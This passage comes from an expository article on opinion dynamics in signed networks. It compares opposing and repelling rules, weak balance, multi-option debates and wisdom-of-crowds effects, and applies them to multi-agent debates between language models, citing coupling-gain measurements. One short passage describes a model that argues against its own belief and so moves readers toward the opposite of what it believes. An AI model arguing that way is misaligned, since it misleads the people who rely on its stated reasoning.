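2. Agents 1 and 3 meet, and repulsion throws them back to -1 and +1.
3. Agents 2 and 3 meet. The gap between them is only 0.5, but repulsion multiplies it by 4 and throws Agent 2 to -1.

Once both camps are at their limits, no meeting can move anyone, because allies agree and opponents have no room to retreat further.

This outcome meets the definition of bipartite consensus, but the final values differ from those under the opposing rule. The two teams of two ended at 0.4 and -0.4 under that rule, whereas strong bounded repulsion would take them to +1 and -1, turning mild disagreement into certainty on both sides. In simulations by Shi, Proutiere and colleagues, even a β of 0.2 produced such a split in every run, and a typical run split within about 300 meetings. They also found that small camps speed up the split, because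 a few agents separate from the rest more easily than many do.

Limits also change the prediction for three mutual critics. The opposing rule sends all three opinions to zero. Under strong bounded repulsion, each opinion goes to one of the two limits, so two of the critics end up on the same side. They stay there because the rule does not separate agents whose opinions are identical.

If the positive links are well connected, strong repulsion prevents the group from settling. Shi, Altafini and Baras again assume that everyone has a link to everyone else, and they require that the positive links still connect the remaining agents if any one agent is removed. If α is above 1/2 and β is large enough, every agent then swings between values near +1 and values near -1 forever. Four agents with five positive links and one negative link meet this connectivity condition. Whenever the two agents joined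 by the negative link meet, repulsion pushes them to opposite limits. The other two agents then carry one opponent's view to the other, which can reverse the opponents' positions before they next meet.

The triangle does not meet the condition, because removing Agent 2 cuts the positive connection between the other two. Shi, Proutiere and colleagues prove a similar result for a version in which sometimes only one member of a pair updates, and their weaker conditions do cover the triangle. In one of their simulations, an agent kept swinging between the limits when β was 7, while the same network reached agreement when β was 0.2.

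In AI debates, all agents usually update at once, which can remove the swings. If the three agents in the triangle update together, with α at 0.3 and β at 0.2, opinions that started at 0.6, 0.2 and -0.2 settle at 1, 0 and -1. The two opponents become certain of opposite answers, and their shared ally ends up undecided.

*Adaptive Collective Decision-Making in Signed Networks* keeps states finite without hard limits by giving each agent a fading memory of its disagreement with its neighbours, which counteracts the current pull or push. The paper tests this model on a network of nine US Supreme Court justices, with friendly links for frequent agreement and hostile links for frequent disagreement in their 2006–2007 votes. The two groups of justices settled on opposite values when the friendly links between them were weak, but the justices formed several clusters when those links were as strong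 as the hostile ones.

### A test that separates the two rules

The simplest test uses two opponents who already agree. Under the repelling rule they stay where they are, and under the opposing rule both drift towards indecision. A model that ignores its neighbour would also stay put, however, so the test needs a second part in which the opponents start with exactly opposite views. With a link strength of 0.25, the states after one round are:

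| Response to the neighbour | Both start at 0.5 | Start at 0.5 and -0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.50 and -0.50 |
| Repelling | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.75 and -0.75 |
| Averaging | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.25 and -0.25 |
| None | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and -0.50 |

Agents move only when they agree under opposition, and only when they disagree under repulsion. To tell which applies, an experimenter would have to ask each model for its own probability that the claim is true, because the arguments it writes may only reflect the role in its prompt.

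### A devil's advocate, a critic and a rival

The opposing rule fits a devil's advocate, which argues against whatever the other side believes, even when it privately agrees. The repelling rule doesn't fit, because a repelling agent at 0.9 that meets a neighbour at 0.6 would argue for the claim even more strongly, when a devil's advocate should argue against it. Shi, Proutiere and colleagues note that the opposing rule can also describe an agent that reverses its true belief before revealing it to an enemy. A model that argues against its own belief does the same, and a reader who trusts the argument moves towards the opposite of what the model believes. But if a prompt assigns a model one fixed side, neither rule applies, because the model's position no longer depends on its neighbour's.

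A fault-finding critic looks for errors in an argument. Finding a flaw in a proof is a reason to be less confident in its conclusion, but seldom a reason to believe the opposite. The natural model is therefore one that pulls the author's belief towards zero, whatever the critic believes. The opposing rule does this when the critic and the author hold the same view, but it has no effect when they hold exactly opposite views. The repelling rule fits worse, because it would make the author more confident whenever the critic is more doubtful than the author.

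The repelling rule is a good description of a rival that tries to differ from its competitor, such as a model instructed to give an answer clearly different from another model's. The rule fails when both start with the same answer, because it then gives neither a direction to move in, whereas a real rival would pick one.

Modeling a debate that mixes these roles therefore takes more than plus and minus signs. Two prompts that both seem to create a negative link can require different rules, and the choice of rule affects whether the modeled group splits, agrees or loses its views.

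### Whether people repel one another

Experiments have found little repulsion among people, although it is a popular explanation for polarisation. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, tested whether strong disagreement or dislike makes people move away from someone else's opinion. In their first experiment, 89 students rated their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, saw one other person's opinion on an issue and rated their own again. Across 617 exposures, people moved towards the other person on average, and each extra point of initial disagreement added about a third of a point to the shift.

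People who already agreed perfectly with the other person moved about 4 points away, whereas the repelling rule leaves agents who agree where they are. The movement may not be a reaction to the other person, because someone who starts in perfect agreement can only stay put or move away.

The second experiment paired 100 students in real time and tried to make some of them dislike their partner. Participants in the dislike condition learned, for example, that their partner had betrayed them in a cooperation game or had chosen to send them an insulting message. After seeing the partner's opinion, 8.7% moved away from it, compared with 7.4% in the control condition, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Most people in both conditions did not change their opinion. However, the manipulation was weak. Average liking was 57 out of 100 in the dislike condition and 60 in the control condition,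 so many participants probably never disliked their partner. The researchers also avoided any mention of groups, so the results do not rule out repulsion between political camps.

A later study, *Polarization on Social Media* (Keijzer, Mäs and Flache, 2024), found weak evidence of repulsion, and only when disagreement was very large. *Opinion Dynamics* adds that the effect also required an ideological difference. In a simulation Keijzer and colleagues based on the measured responses, less personalised content reduced polarisation. If repulsion had been strong, contact with opposing views would have been harmful.

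Evidence for repulsion is stronger where group identity is involved. *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* describes a study in which Republicans became more conservative after seeing more liberal content, but Democrats did not move left after seeing right-leaning content. In *Politically Contaminated Clothes, Chocolates, and Charities*, people rated clothing as less appealing after seeing it on a politician from the party they liked least. They also avoided products popular with that party's supporters, and did so more strongly when members of their own group could see their choices. The product experiments measured tastes rather than beliefs, but they suggest that who holds a view can matter more than how far it is from one's own. That favours fixed negative links over repulsion that depends only on distance.

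Some apparent repulsion may be a product of the analysis. Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* that researchers often compare a person's movement with the average opinion around them, although the person may have paid attention to only one source. Suppose someone at 0 sees opinions of 0.8 and -1, takes only the first seriously and moves to 0.2. The average of the two opinions is -0.1, so the person seems to have moved away from the group, although they moved toward one of its members. A general drift in opinion can also look like repulsion. Both problems could arise in AI debates, where a model reads several answers at once and may have a leaning of its own.

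Polarisation among people does not require repulsion either. *Opinion Dynamics* describes an experiment by Mäs and Flache in which the exchange of arguments could explain polarisation without negative influence. The evidence for language models is also mixed. Yang found no spontaneous repulsion in five leading models, but in *A Large Language Model-Driven Agent-Based Modeling Framework with Multi-Round Communication* (2026), AI agents that played people discussing vaccines often moved away from their neighbours' views.

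## Debates with several possible answers and few rounds

The two-camp theorem assumes that every view has an opposite, and it describes where a group ends up after unlimited time. AI debates often meet neither condition, because many test questions have four options and the models usually exchange answers for only two or three rounds.

### What "not B" leaves open

On a question with options A, B, C and D, an agent that opposes B could move to any of the other three. Open calculations have a similar problem. In the concert debate, the opposite of 40 people would be -40 people. If we measure from 39 instead of zero, the opposite of 40 becomes 38, but then where a critic goes depends on the starting point we choose.

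The simplest repair is to choose at random. Cisneros-Velarde, Chan and Bullo (2019), in *Polarization and Fluctuations in Signed Social Networks*, describe a rule from *Opinion Propagation Over Signed Networks* in which an agent copies a positive neighbour's answer but, facing a negative neighbour, picks at random any answer except that neighbour's. With two options, this is the opposite answer. With four, a critic may drop an answer that already differed from its neighbour's, so a group of mutual critics never settles. In the long run, each critic gives each option a quarter of the time, whatever the starting answers.

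### A separate claim for each option

Another repair gives each agent four states, one for each claim of the form "the answer is A", and applies the opposing rule to each claim separately. Suppose Agent 1 is sure of A, Agent 2 is sure of B, and they oppose each other. By the two-camp theorem, they end as follows:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, start | 1 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| Agent 1, limit | 1 | -1 | 0 | 0 |
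| Agent 2, start | -1 | 1 | -1 | -1 |
| Agent 2, limit | -1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The agents still disagree about A and B, but both become undecided about C and D, which both had ruled out. Their beliefs are also inconsistent. If -1 stands for a probability of 0% and +1 for 100%, Agent 1 ends up giving A 100% and C and D 50% each, a total of 200%.

If the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100% after every round, the agents do not stay split. With β at 0.25, Agent 1's confidence in A falls to 67% after one round and 50% after two, and in the limit both agents give every option 25%. This happens because rejecting B spreads support over the three other answers, and each gets too little to keep the agents apart. On a four-option question, even two opponents in a balanced network can therefore neutralise each other.

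### Vectors and matrices

*Matrix-weighted networks for modeling multidimensional dynamics* (Tian, Kojaku and colleagues, 2024) represents an agent's views as a list of numbers, or vector. Each link has a matrix that transforms the neighbour's vector, and the agent moves towards the result. An ordinary negative link is the one-dimensional case, where the matrix is the number -1. On a four-option question, the matrix could swap A with B and C with D, so that an agent whose opponent supports A moves towards B.

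A network is coherent, the counterpart of balanced, if following the transformations around any loop brings every vector back unchanged. Its agents then divide into camps, possibly more than two, and each camp settles on its own version of a shared average. We find this average by translating all the starting vectors into one camp's terms and taking the mean, which we then translate into the terms of each other camp. We used the same method to prove the two-camp theorem, where the translation was a change of sign.

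Tian and colleagues conclude that all states go to zero in any network that is not coherent. Relabelling the options is an exception, because it never changes the total support. With four options, if the relabellings around a loop keep moving support through all of them, every agent ends up giving each option 25%.

This repair requires someone to choose the matrices, because a prompt to disagree does not specify that a model should respond to answer A with B and to answer C with D.

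Representing opinions as vectors does not solve the problem by itself either. In Wang, Shao and colleagues (2024), *Sufficient Condition on Bipartite Consensus of Weakly Connected Matrix-weighted Networks*, bipartite consensus still requires one camp to end at a vector and the other at its negative. If full support for B is (0, 1, 0, 0), its negative is (0, -1, 0, 0), which does not select another option.

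Their matrices do allow a link to carry some issues but not others. If the links whose signs contradict the two camps all leave out the same issue, the camps may still divide over that issue. For example, two teammates who quarrel only about C could still oppose the other team over A.

### More than two hostile camps

A group with several answers might also have several camps. In 1967 the sociologist James Davis proposed a looser form of balance, now called weak balance, which allows any number of camps with only positive links inside them and only negative links between them. According to Shi, Altafini and Baras, a network is weakly balanced if and only if no cycle contains exactly one negative link. In such a cycle, two agents would be enemies although a chain of friends connects them. Three agents who all criticize each other meet this condition, with each agent as its own camp.

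Under the opposing rule, every opinion in a weakly balanced group goes to zero unless the group can also be divided into two camps. When enemies instead repel each other strongly and opinions are kept within limits, Shi, Altafini and Baras show that each camp ends together at -1 or +1 from almost all starting states, under the same conditions as their two-camp result. If there are more than two camps, some enemies therefore end up in full agreement.

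The proof starts once two agents from different camps have reached opposite limits. Each first brings its allies to its own limit. An agent from a third camp can then meet an enemy at +1 if its state is below zero, which pushes it to -1, or an enemy at -1 if its state is above zero, which pushes it to +1. It then brings its allies to the same limit. With 12 agents in three camps, 28 suitable meetings are enough, and random meetings eventually produce such a sequence. The third camp then stays at its limit, because repulsion only widens existing differences and there are none between the camp and the enemies at that limit.

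That last step depends on the form of the repulsion. In Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues' model, the repulsion does not depend on how far apart two enemies are. When they meet, the one with the lower state moves a fixed fraction of the way to the bottom of the scale, and the other moves towards the top. Two hostile camps polarise, but a third cannot settle. Suppose the fraction is one half and a member of the third camp starts at 0. Meeting an enemy at +1 moves it to -0.5, and then meeting an enemy at -1 moves it to 0.25.

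Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues prove that this fluctuation continues forever if two camps start at the ends of the scale and the others start between them. In simulations with three camps, of three, four and five agents, and random starting states, two camps also went to the extremes while the third kept fluctuating. They find this outcome more intuitive than one in which a group of enemies all become indifferent.

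De Pasquale and Valcher obtain one stable value for each camp by changing how much weight agents give to their own opinions. When all agents are linked to each other with equal strength, one suitable choice of weights brings each camp to its starting average minus the average of the whole group. Three equally large camps that start at averages of 0.6, 0.3 and -0.3 would end at 0.4, 0.1 and -0.5. The agents cannot work out these weights themselves, so a designer who knows the camps has to set them. This makes the result more useful for controlling a group than for predicting a debate.

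*Adaptive Collective Decision-Making in Signed Networks* derives agreement, two camps and several clusters from the model with a fading memory of disagreement. It takes a division into two groups as given and compares each agent's friendly and hostile links within and between the groups. Agreement is possible if friendly links outweigh hostile ones in both cases, and two opposed camps are possible if hostile links dominate only between the groups. Each outcome also requires a condition on electrical resistance like the one behind the tipping point. Other patterns of links can produce clusters. In simulations with groups of 45 and 35 agents, the population agreed when about 10% of the links between the groups were hostile, formed clusters at 50% and split into two camps at 90%.

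These simulations changed both the signs and a setting called τ, which controls how slowly the memory responds. It was 10 billion for agreement and for two camps but 0.1 for clusters. A small τ keeps final opinions close to the starting ones. By the paper's formula, two agents who start at 1 and -1 and share a friendly link of strength 1 end at 0.83 and -0.83 if τ is 0.1. A group can therefore end with several different opinions because of memory rather than hostility. The model also places all opinions on a single scale, so it does not define an opposite for one of four unordered options.

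### Three forecasts for the cube question

The cube question shows how much the choice of repair matters. The possible answers were 18, 13, 1001 and 31, and the three agents began with 18, 1001 and 31. Suppose the researchers had told all three to criticise one another.

If the opposing rule is applied to each option as a separate claim, the agents end up undecided about all four options, because three mutual critics form an unbalanced triangle.

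For the matrix repair, we can put the options in a circle in the order 18, 1001, 31, 13. Agent 2 opposes Agent 1 by going one step further round the circle, and Agent 3 does the same to Agent 2. Agents 1 and 3 are two steps apart in either direction. These links are coherent and the starting answers fit them, so no agent changes its answer and three camps remain. If Agent 1 also opposed Agent 3 by going one step further round, the loop would add up to three steps and not return to its start, so every agent would end up giving each option 25%.

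The third repair puts the options on one scale in order of size, with 13 at -1, 18 at -1/3, 31 at 1/3 and 1001 at +1. Under bounded repulsion with β at 2 or more, every agent ends at 13 or 1001. At least one adopts 13, which no agent had proposed, and no agent keeps the correct answer, 31.

| Repair | Agent 1 (starts at 18) | Agent 2 (starts at 1001) | Agent 3 (starts at 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate claims | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
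| Coherent relabelling | 18 | 1001 | 31 |
| One scale with strong repulsion | 13 or 1001 | 1001 | 13 or 1001 |

Even the choice of scale affects the forecast. If we arranged the options in the order the question lists them, the two extremes would be 18 and 31. All three agents in the actual debate chose 31, but this does not refute any of the repairs because nobody had told them to oppose one another.

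The forecasts also differ less after a few rounds than in the limit. With separate claims and β at 0.25, each agent's state after three rounds is 0.56 for its own first answer, 0 for the answer 13, and -0.28 for each of the other two options. If the agents had to choose one option each, they would still give three different answers, as they would under coherent relabelling.

### How far three rounds go

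The convergence rate shows how close a short debate comes to its limit. For the opposing rule with mutual links, Shi, Altafini and Baras express this rate as a single number, ρ, which can be calculated from the table of weights. After t rounds, at most ρ^t of the starting distance to the limit is left. With all link strengths at 0.15, four small groups compare as follows:

| Group | ρ | Most that can be left after 3 rounds | Rounds until at most 5% is left |
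|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams of two, all reading one another | 0.40 | 6% | 4 |
| Ring of four critics | 0.70 | 34% | 9 |
| Ring of ten critics | 0.943 | 84% | 51 |
| Ring of ten with one positive link | 0.985 | 96% | 203 |

In theory, the balanced ring of ten critics can stay split forever, while opinions in the unbalanced ring, which has one positive link, go to zero. If the agents in both rings start alternately at +1 and -1, no opinion in the balanced ring changes. After three rounds in the unbalanced ring, the two agents joined by the positive link have weakened to 0.44 and -0.44, and four agents have not moved because influence travels only one link per round. All ten are still on their original sides, so an experimenter who recorded only which side each agent took could not yet tell the two rings apart.

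Temporary camps also appear in the matrix model. Tian and colleagues simulated 120 agents in three blocks and disturbed some of the links so that the network was no longer coherent. The agents first approached the three-camp pattern of the undisturbed network, then later moved away from it. A split after a few rounds is therefore weak evidence that the camps will last.

Small groups in which everyone reads everyone else are the most favourable case for the theorem, but even there, agents must respond to each other strongly enough to get close to their limit in a few rounds. If two opponents followed the opposing rule with β equal to the lowest coupling gain that Yang measured, 0.15, up to 34% of the distance to their limit would be left after three rounds. With the highest gain, 0.43, 0.3% would be left. This calculation uses the size of the measured response, but not its direction.

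An experimenter can avoid relying on the limit by applying the rule for exactly as many rounds as the debate lasts. But the states after three rounds depend on α and β even where the limit does not, so the experimenter would have to measure both strengths before the debate or let the agents talk for much longer, as Yazici and colleagues did with their 80 rounds.

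## Where truth enters a signed network

Predicting every agent's final state would not show which agents are right, because neither the opposing rule nor the repelling rule depends on whether the claim is true. Replacing a claim with its negation changes the sign of every agent's state, so 0.8 becomes -0.8. Both rules use only sums and differences of states, so all later states change sign too. The two teams of two from the earlier example end at 0.4 and -0.4 whether the claim is true or false, so the first team is right only if the claim is true.

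Information about the truth can therefore enter the network only through something other than the signs. The agents' starting states may contain it, or an outside source may keep pulling agents towards the truth during the debate.

### Averaging away independent errors

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, study when the DeGroot rule turns many inaccurate initial beliefs into an accurate shared one. They assume that each agent's initial belief equals the truth plus an independent random error with mean zero, and that no agent starts out almost perfectly informed. The group agrees on a weighted average of the initial beliefs, in which each agent's weight measures its long-run influence. As the group grows, the shared belief approaches the truth if and only if the largest weight goes to zero.

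The final error is the weighted average of the individual errors, so the individual errors cancel out if every weight becomes tiny. But if one agent keeps a substantial weight, its error stays in the result no matter how many others take part.

When attention is mutual and each agent weights its neighbours equally, an agent's influence is proportional to its number of neighbours. In the earlier group of three agents in a line, Agent 2 had a weight of 3/7, since each agent also counts as its own neighbour. If more agents join who read only Agent 2 and themselves, Agent 2's weight falls towards 1/3 but never below it, so at least a third of its error remains. In a debate where everyone reads everyone else, each of n agents has a weight of only 1/n.

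A small group can do the same damage as a single central agent if everyone gives it substantial attention, directly or through others. Golub and Jackson also note that the speed of agreement is unrelated to its accuracy, so quick agreement in a debate doesn't indicate that the answer is right.

Independence of errors is a strong assumption. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (Razaq and Altafini, 2025) shows that correlation can cancel the benefit of a large group. For example, if every two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten first beliefs reduces the variance of the error to 55% of one agent's, and averaging a million only reduces it to 50%. Copies of the same AI model may well make correlated errors. If the errors also lean in one direction, averaging does not reduce that bias.

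### What opposition does to a good start

Eger (2013) asked in *Opinion dynamics and wisdom under out-group discrimination* whether agents can still find the truth when they oppose members of another group. Eger's model generalises the opposing rule by letting agents invert their enemies' opinions in different ways. An opinion is neutral for an agent if inverting it leaves it unchanged. Only zero is neutral under the ordinary opposing rule.

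Eger proves that on a continuous scale, a group can settle only on a shared opinion that is neutral for every agent who gives any weight to enemies. In one example, six agents from four hostile groups all start at 0.25 and then move apart. So the group cannot settle on a truth that is not neutral, even if every agent starts with it. When the group splits, at most one camp can be right, and Eger suspects that none will be, because each camp's final opinion depends on the other's.

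Adding more agents removes random errors but not the loss of confidence. Suppose initial beliefs average 0.2, on the correct side of zero, and researchers assign 60% of the agents to one camp and 40% to the other. By the two-camp theorem, as the group grows, the larger camp's belief approaches 0.04 and the smaller camp's approaches -0.04.

A majority vote would still give the right answer in a very large group, because the larger camp ends on the correct side. Small groups are less reliable. With ten agents and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, plain averaging ends on the correct side about 98% of the time, but with camps of six and four, the larger camp does so only about 66% of the time. The rate drops because opposition cuts the average belief to a fifth while the random error in the final value stays the same size.

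Agents who must choose between two answers can be more robust than agents whose opinions lie on a continuous scale. In Eger's discrete model, each agent inverts its enemies' answers, then adopts the answer with the most weight. A unanimous correct answer survives if every agent gives less than half its weight to enemies. Suppose three allies and one opponent all start with the right answer, and each weights all four answers equally, including its own. The allies keep the right answer, and the opponent switches to the wrong one. On a continuous scale, the allies would lose half their confidence.

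Razaq and Altafini give an example in which three agents estimate a quantity whose true value is 5. Agent 1 opposes the other two, and the group reaches bipartite consensus. Averaged over many repetitions, Agent 1 ends at -1.96 and the others at 1.96, so the expected group average is 0.65. The variance of this average falls from 1.44 to 0.10 during the discussion. They interpret this fall as the agents becoming more convinced of a "false truth".

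The variance measures how much the group average would differ between repetitions, not how confident the agents are. It falls partly because opposite values cancel out in the average, which would always be exactly zero with two equal camps. Each camp's final value has a variance of 0.92.

### When a negative weight helps

Negative links do less harm if the group still reaches agreement, which can happen under the repelling rule when repulsion is weak. The weights on the starting opinions then add up to 1, although some may be negative. Razaq and Altafini show that the expected final opinion therefore equals the truth if the starting opinions are right on average.

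The random error may grow or shrink. In one of their examples, the error variances of three agents are 6, 1 and 1, and the least accurate agent gets a weight of -0.12. The variance of the group's opinion falls from 0.89 to 0.80 because that agent no longer has a third of the weight, not because its weight is negative. When errors are independent, the best weights are always positive, and here they would reduce the variance to 0.46.

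Correlated errors can make a negative weight the best choice. Razaq and Altafini consider two agents with error variances of 2 and 60 and a covariance of 10. The second tends to err in the same direction as the first, but much further, so subtracting a little of its opinion cancels part of the first agent's error. With weights of 1.19 and -0.19, the combined opinion has an error variance of 0.48, compared with 2 for the first agent alone. To use this method, a designer has to know how the agents' errors are related, and telling one model to disagree with another does not provide that information.

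### Adding a source of information

*Affective Polarization, Media Outlets, and Opinion Dynamics* (Della Lena, Merlino and Zenou, 2026) adds an outside source, such as a news outlet, to the opposing rule. The absolute values of an agent's weights, including its weight on the source, still add up to 1.

If every agent gives some weight to an unbiased source, starting opinions no longer affect the outcome. Agent i ends at b_i θ, where θ is the truth and b_i depends on the network and the weights. Everyone learns the truth if there is no hostility, because every b_i then equals 1. Hostility lowers every b_i below 1, and agents with more direct or indirect contact with the other camp end further from the truth.

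Their main example has six agents in a ring, with Agents 1 to 3 in one camp and Agents 4 to 6 in the other. Suppose the truth is 1, and each agent gives 10% of its weight to the source and splits the rest equally among itself and its two neighbours. Agents 2 and 5, whose neighbours are both allies, end at 0.31, and the other four end at 0.19. If the source gets 40% of the weight, these values rise to 0.78 and 0.56.

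Della Lena and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues as evidence that hostility prevents learning. In the experiment, liberals and conservatives interpreted NASA data on Arctic sea ice. When they discussed the data without seeing party logos, both groups reached 90% accuracy in their forecasts. When logos were visible, participants kept their original views and the groups stayed polarised. The contrast suggests that group identity matters, but it does not show that people adopted the opposite of their opponents' opinions, because people who ignored the other side would also have kept their views.

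### Two camps and one outside pull

A small model made up for illustration shows how hostility and an outside pull compete. Its opposing version is the simplest case of the rule that Della Lena and colleagues study, with one agent in each camp. Let a and b be the states of the two camps, β the strength of the hostility between them and η the strength of a pull towards a fixed value p. Under the opposing rule:

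a(t+1) = a − β(a + b) + η(p − a)

b(t+1) = b − β(a + b) + η(p − b)

If we subtract the second equation from the first, the hostility terms cancel. The gap between the camps shrinks by a fraction η each round, so both end at the same value:

a = b = ηp/(η + 2β)

Even a weak pull therefore brings both camps to the same side, although they end up less sure than p. The pull acts like an agent that both camps trust and whose opinion never changes, so it makes the network unbalanced.

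Under the repelling rule, the hostility term is +β(a − b) for the first camp and +β(b − a) for the second. The average of the two camps approaches p, while the gap between them is multiplied by 1 + 2β − η each round. If 2β is smaller than η, the gap closes and both camps reach p, but if 2β is larger, the gap grows. With two hostile camps, the pull toward p therefore raises the tipping point for β from zero to η/2.

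Suppose that p is 1 and η is 0.1, that the camps start at 0.5 and -0.5, and that no state can go beyond +1 or -1:

| Rule | β | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 0.20 | 0.55 and -0.35 | 0.54 and -0.19 | 0.37 and 0.03 | 0.20 and 0.20 |
| Opposing | 0.04 | 0.55 and -0.35 | 0.61 and -0.12 | 0.65 and 0.30 | 0.56 and 0.56 |
| Repelling | 0.20 | 0.75 and -0.55 | 1.00 and -0.82 | 1.00 and -1.00 | 1.00 and -1.00 |
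| Repelling | 0.04 | 0.59 and -0.39 | 0.74 and -0.20 | 1.00 and 0.24 | 1.00 and 1.00 |

After three rounds, the camps are on opposite sides in every row, but they stay there only if repulsion is strong. The limits on the states also help the pull, because the first camp can't move further away once it reaches +1. With p at 1, a lasting split therefore requires β to be larger than η. If β is between 0.05 and 0.1, the gap grows at first and then closes.

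Evidence that reaches only one camp can instead push the other away from the truth. Under the opposing rule, if only the first camp is pulled towards 1, it ends at 1 and the second camp ends at -1. Della Lena and colleagues prove a milder version for groups in which everyone has some access to an unbiased source. If one camp starts giving that source more attention, that camp moves closer to the truth and the other moves further away.

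### Different pulls and shared errors

The two camps may also feel pulls of equal strength towards different values, p_a and p_b. Under the opposing rule, the hostility terms still cancel when we subtract one equation from the other, and the final gap is

a − b = p_a − p_b

whatever β is. With pulls towards 1 and 0.4 and η at 0.1, the camps end as follows:

| β | First camp | Second camp | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
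| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.44 | -0.16 | 0.60 |

Hostility lowers both states by the same amount. At a strength of 0.20, it puts the camps on opposite sides even though both pulls favour the claim. If the pulls are towards 1 and -1 instead, the camps end at exactly 1 and -1 for every β, including zero, which looks like perfect bipartite consensus. The size of the final gap therefore cannot show whether two camps oppose or ignore each other. A positive link would shrink the gap, since averaging with a strength of 0.20 would reduce the one in the table from 0.60 to 0.12.

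If the claim is true, the second camp's source is biased, since it pulls towards 0.4 rather than 1. When β is 0.20, correcting that source moves the second camp from -0.16 to 0.20, but it also moves the first camp from 0.44 to 0.20, because the first camp no longer benefits from opposing a mistaken one.

Della Lena and colleagues find the same pattern in larger networks. Hostility makes biases in the same direction partly cancel and biases in opposite directions reinforce each other. Slightly reducing both camps' biases brings each camp's average closer to the truth and reduces disagreement only if the biases are in opposite directions and large enough.

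Biased sources can produce more accurate opinions than unbiased ones. Suppose the true value is 0.2, but both sources report 1. With β at 0.20 and η at 0.1, both camps end at exactly 0.2, whereas accurate sources would have left them at 0.04. The opinions are accurate only because the exaggeration happens to offset the effect of hostility at these values of β and η.

The equations do not require p to be true. It may represent evidence, such as a calculation every agent can check, or an error that all the agents share. If a claim is true but p is -1, the opposing rule takes both camps to -0.20 when β is 0.20 and to -0.56 when β is 0.04. Weak repulsion takes them to -1.

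Two hostile AI models could therefore agree because of good evidence or because they share a mistake. An experimenter could test which by changing the evidence while keeping the models and their instructions the same. If the evidence caused the agreement, the final answers should change with it, whereas a shared mistake should keep pulling the models towards the same answer.

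## Does criticism push AI models away from one another?

The opposing and repelling rules differ in many ways, but under both, if an agent has a negative link of strength β to a neighbour, raising the neighbour's state by one unit lowers the agent's next state by β. Researchers can therefore look for negative links by changing only a neighbour's stated opinion and recording which way the model's answer moves.

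### Five leading models

Yang ran this test with opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model read a neighbour's opinion at several points on the scale, and Yang fitted a straight line to the model's updated opinions. The slope of that line is the coupling gain. It was 0.43 for DeepSeek, 0.28 for Qwen3.7 Max, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude. A negative link would have given a negative slope, so all five models behaved as if the link were positive. The values hardly varied over 20 repetitions, and rewording the prompt did not change them.

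The models also responded about as much to an impersonal number as to a neighbour. DeepSeek's gain was 0.50 with a number and 0.47 with a neighbour, and Claude's was 0.09 and 0.11. In a signed network, the direction of influence depends on who holds an opinion, but these models seem to have treated the opinion as evidence regardless of who held it.

Yang summarises a model's response to a hostile neighbour in a backfire coefficient, which is positive if the model moves away, zero if it stays put and negative if it moves closer. Since none of the five models moved away, none had a positive coefficient. In Yang's equations for two communities, the gap between their average opinions is multiplied in each round by

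1 + 2 × coupling gain × backfire coefficient × share of links that cross between the communities

With DeepSeek's gain and a quarter of the links crossing, a coefficient of -1 shrinks the gap by about a fifth per round, and a coefficient of +1 widens it by the same amount. A coefficient of zero leaves the gap unchanged.

Yang also ran live groups in which one community started with low opinions and the other with high ones. With ordinary prompts, the gap shrank to between 0.38 and 0.55 of its starting size, depending on the model. With prompts that induced confirmation bias, it grew slightly, to between 1.02 and 1.09 times its starting size. Yang concludes that models do not polarise spontaneously but that a prompt can keep them apart.

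The second result does not show what kind of link the prompt created. A ratio near 1 fits agents that ignore the other community. It also fits agents that follow the opposing rule, if the communities started at equal distances from the middle of the scale, because that rule does not move communities whose views are already exactly opposite. Steady repulsion would have widened the gap in every round, so growth of 2% to 9% over a whole run suggests at most weak repulsion. Starting both communities on the same side of the scale would distinguish the first two explanations, since only the opposing rule would then move them.

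### Real averaging or the model's own answer

A group can also move because its members share a model prior, the answer a model leans toward on its own. To test for this, Yang starts the same group from several different average opinions and compares where it ends. Each one-point increase in the starting mean raises the final mean by one point (a slope of 1) if the agents average their opinions, but has no effect (a slope of 0) if the model prior determines the outcome.

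The equation behind the diagnostic gives each agent three pulls. The neighbours have weight γ, which is the coupling gain, the model prior p has weight η, and the agent's first opinion has the rest. If the agents' influence on one another is balanced, so that averaging alone preserves the mean, a group with starting mean m₀ comes to rest at a mean m that satisfies

m = γm + (1 − γ − η)m₀ + ηp

Solving for m gives

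m = (1 − κ)m₀ + κp, where κ = η/(1 − γ)

The slope is therefore 1 − κ. With η at 0.1, κ is 0.12 for a gain of 0.15 and 0.18 for a gain of 0.43. Stronger coupling increases the effect of the prior, because the prior also reaches each agent through its neighbours.

On debatable subjects such as remote work and nuclear power, groups of four different models ended within about one point of their starting mean. On settled questions, the shift depended on the model. On the claim that the Earth is flat, the mean fell by about 46 points for both Claude and GPT-5.5 and by 18 for DeepSeek, but by only 0.2 for Gemini. On the claim that vaccines are harmful, it fell by 28 points for Claude, 27 for GPT-5.5, 6.5 for DeepSeek and 0.4 for Gemini.

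Some of these falls might be an effect of the scale's lower limit, since the prior on a flat Earth is close to 0. Yang therefore added facts with answers inside the scale, such as the share of the Earth's surface covered by water, about 71%. Groups of Qwen agents reached that value whether they started at 15 or 90. DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed near their starting mean, even when it was wrong. Yang used the diagnostic to argue that an earlier report of consensus by Chuang and colleagues had mixed real averaging with the effect of the model prior.

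### One neighbour does not predict a group

The coupling gain changes with the form of the message and the number of neighbours. When the neighbour gave a written argument instead of a number, GPT-5.5's gain rose from 0.18 to 0.35, while DeepSeek's fell from 0.43 to 0.27. When the models saw five numerical opinions instead of one, Claude's gain rose from 0.15 to 0.42 and GPT-5.5's from 0.18 to 0.67.

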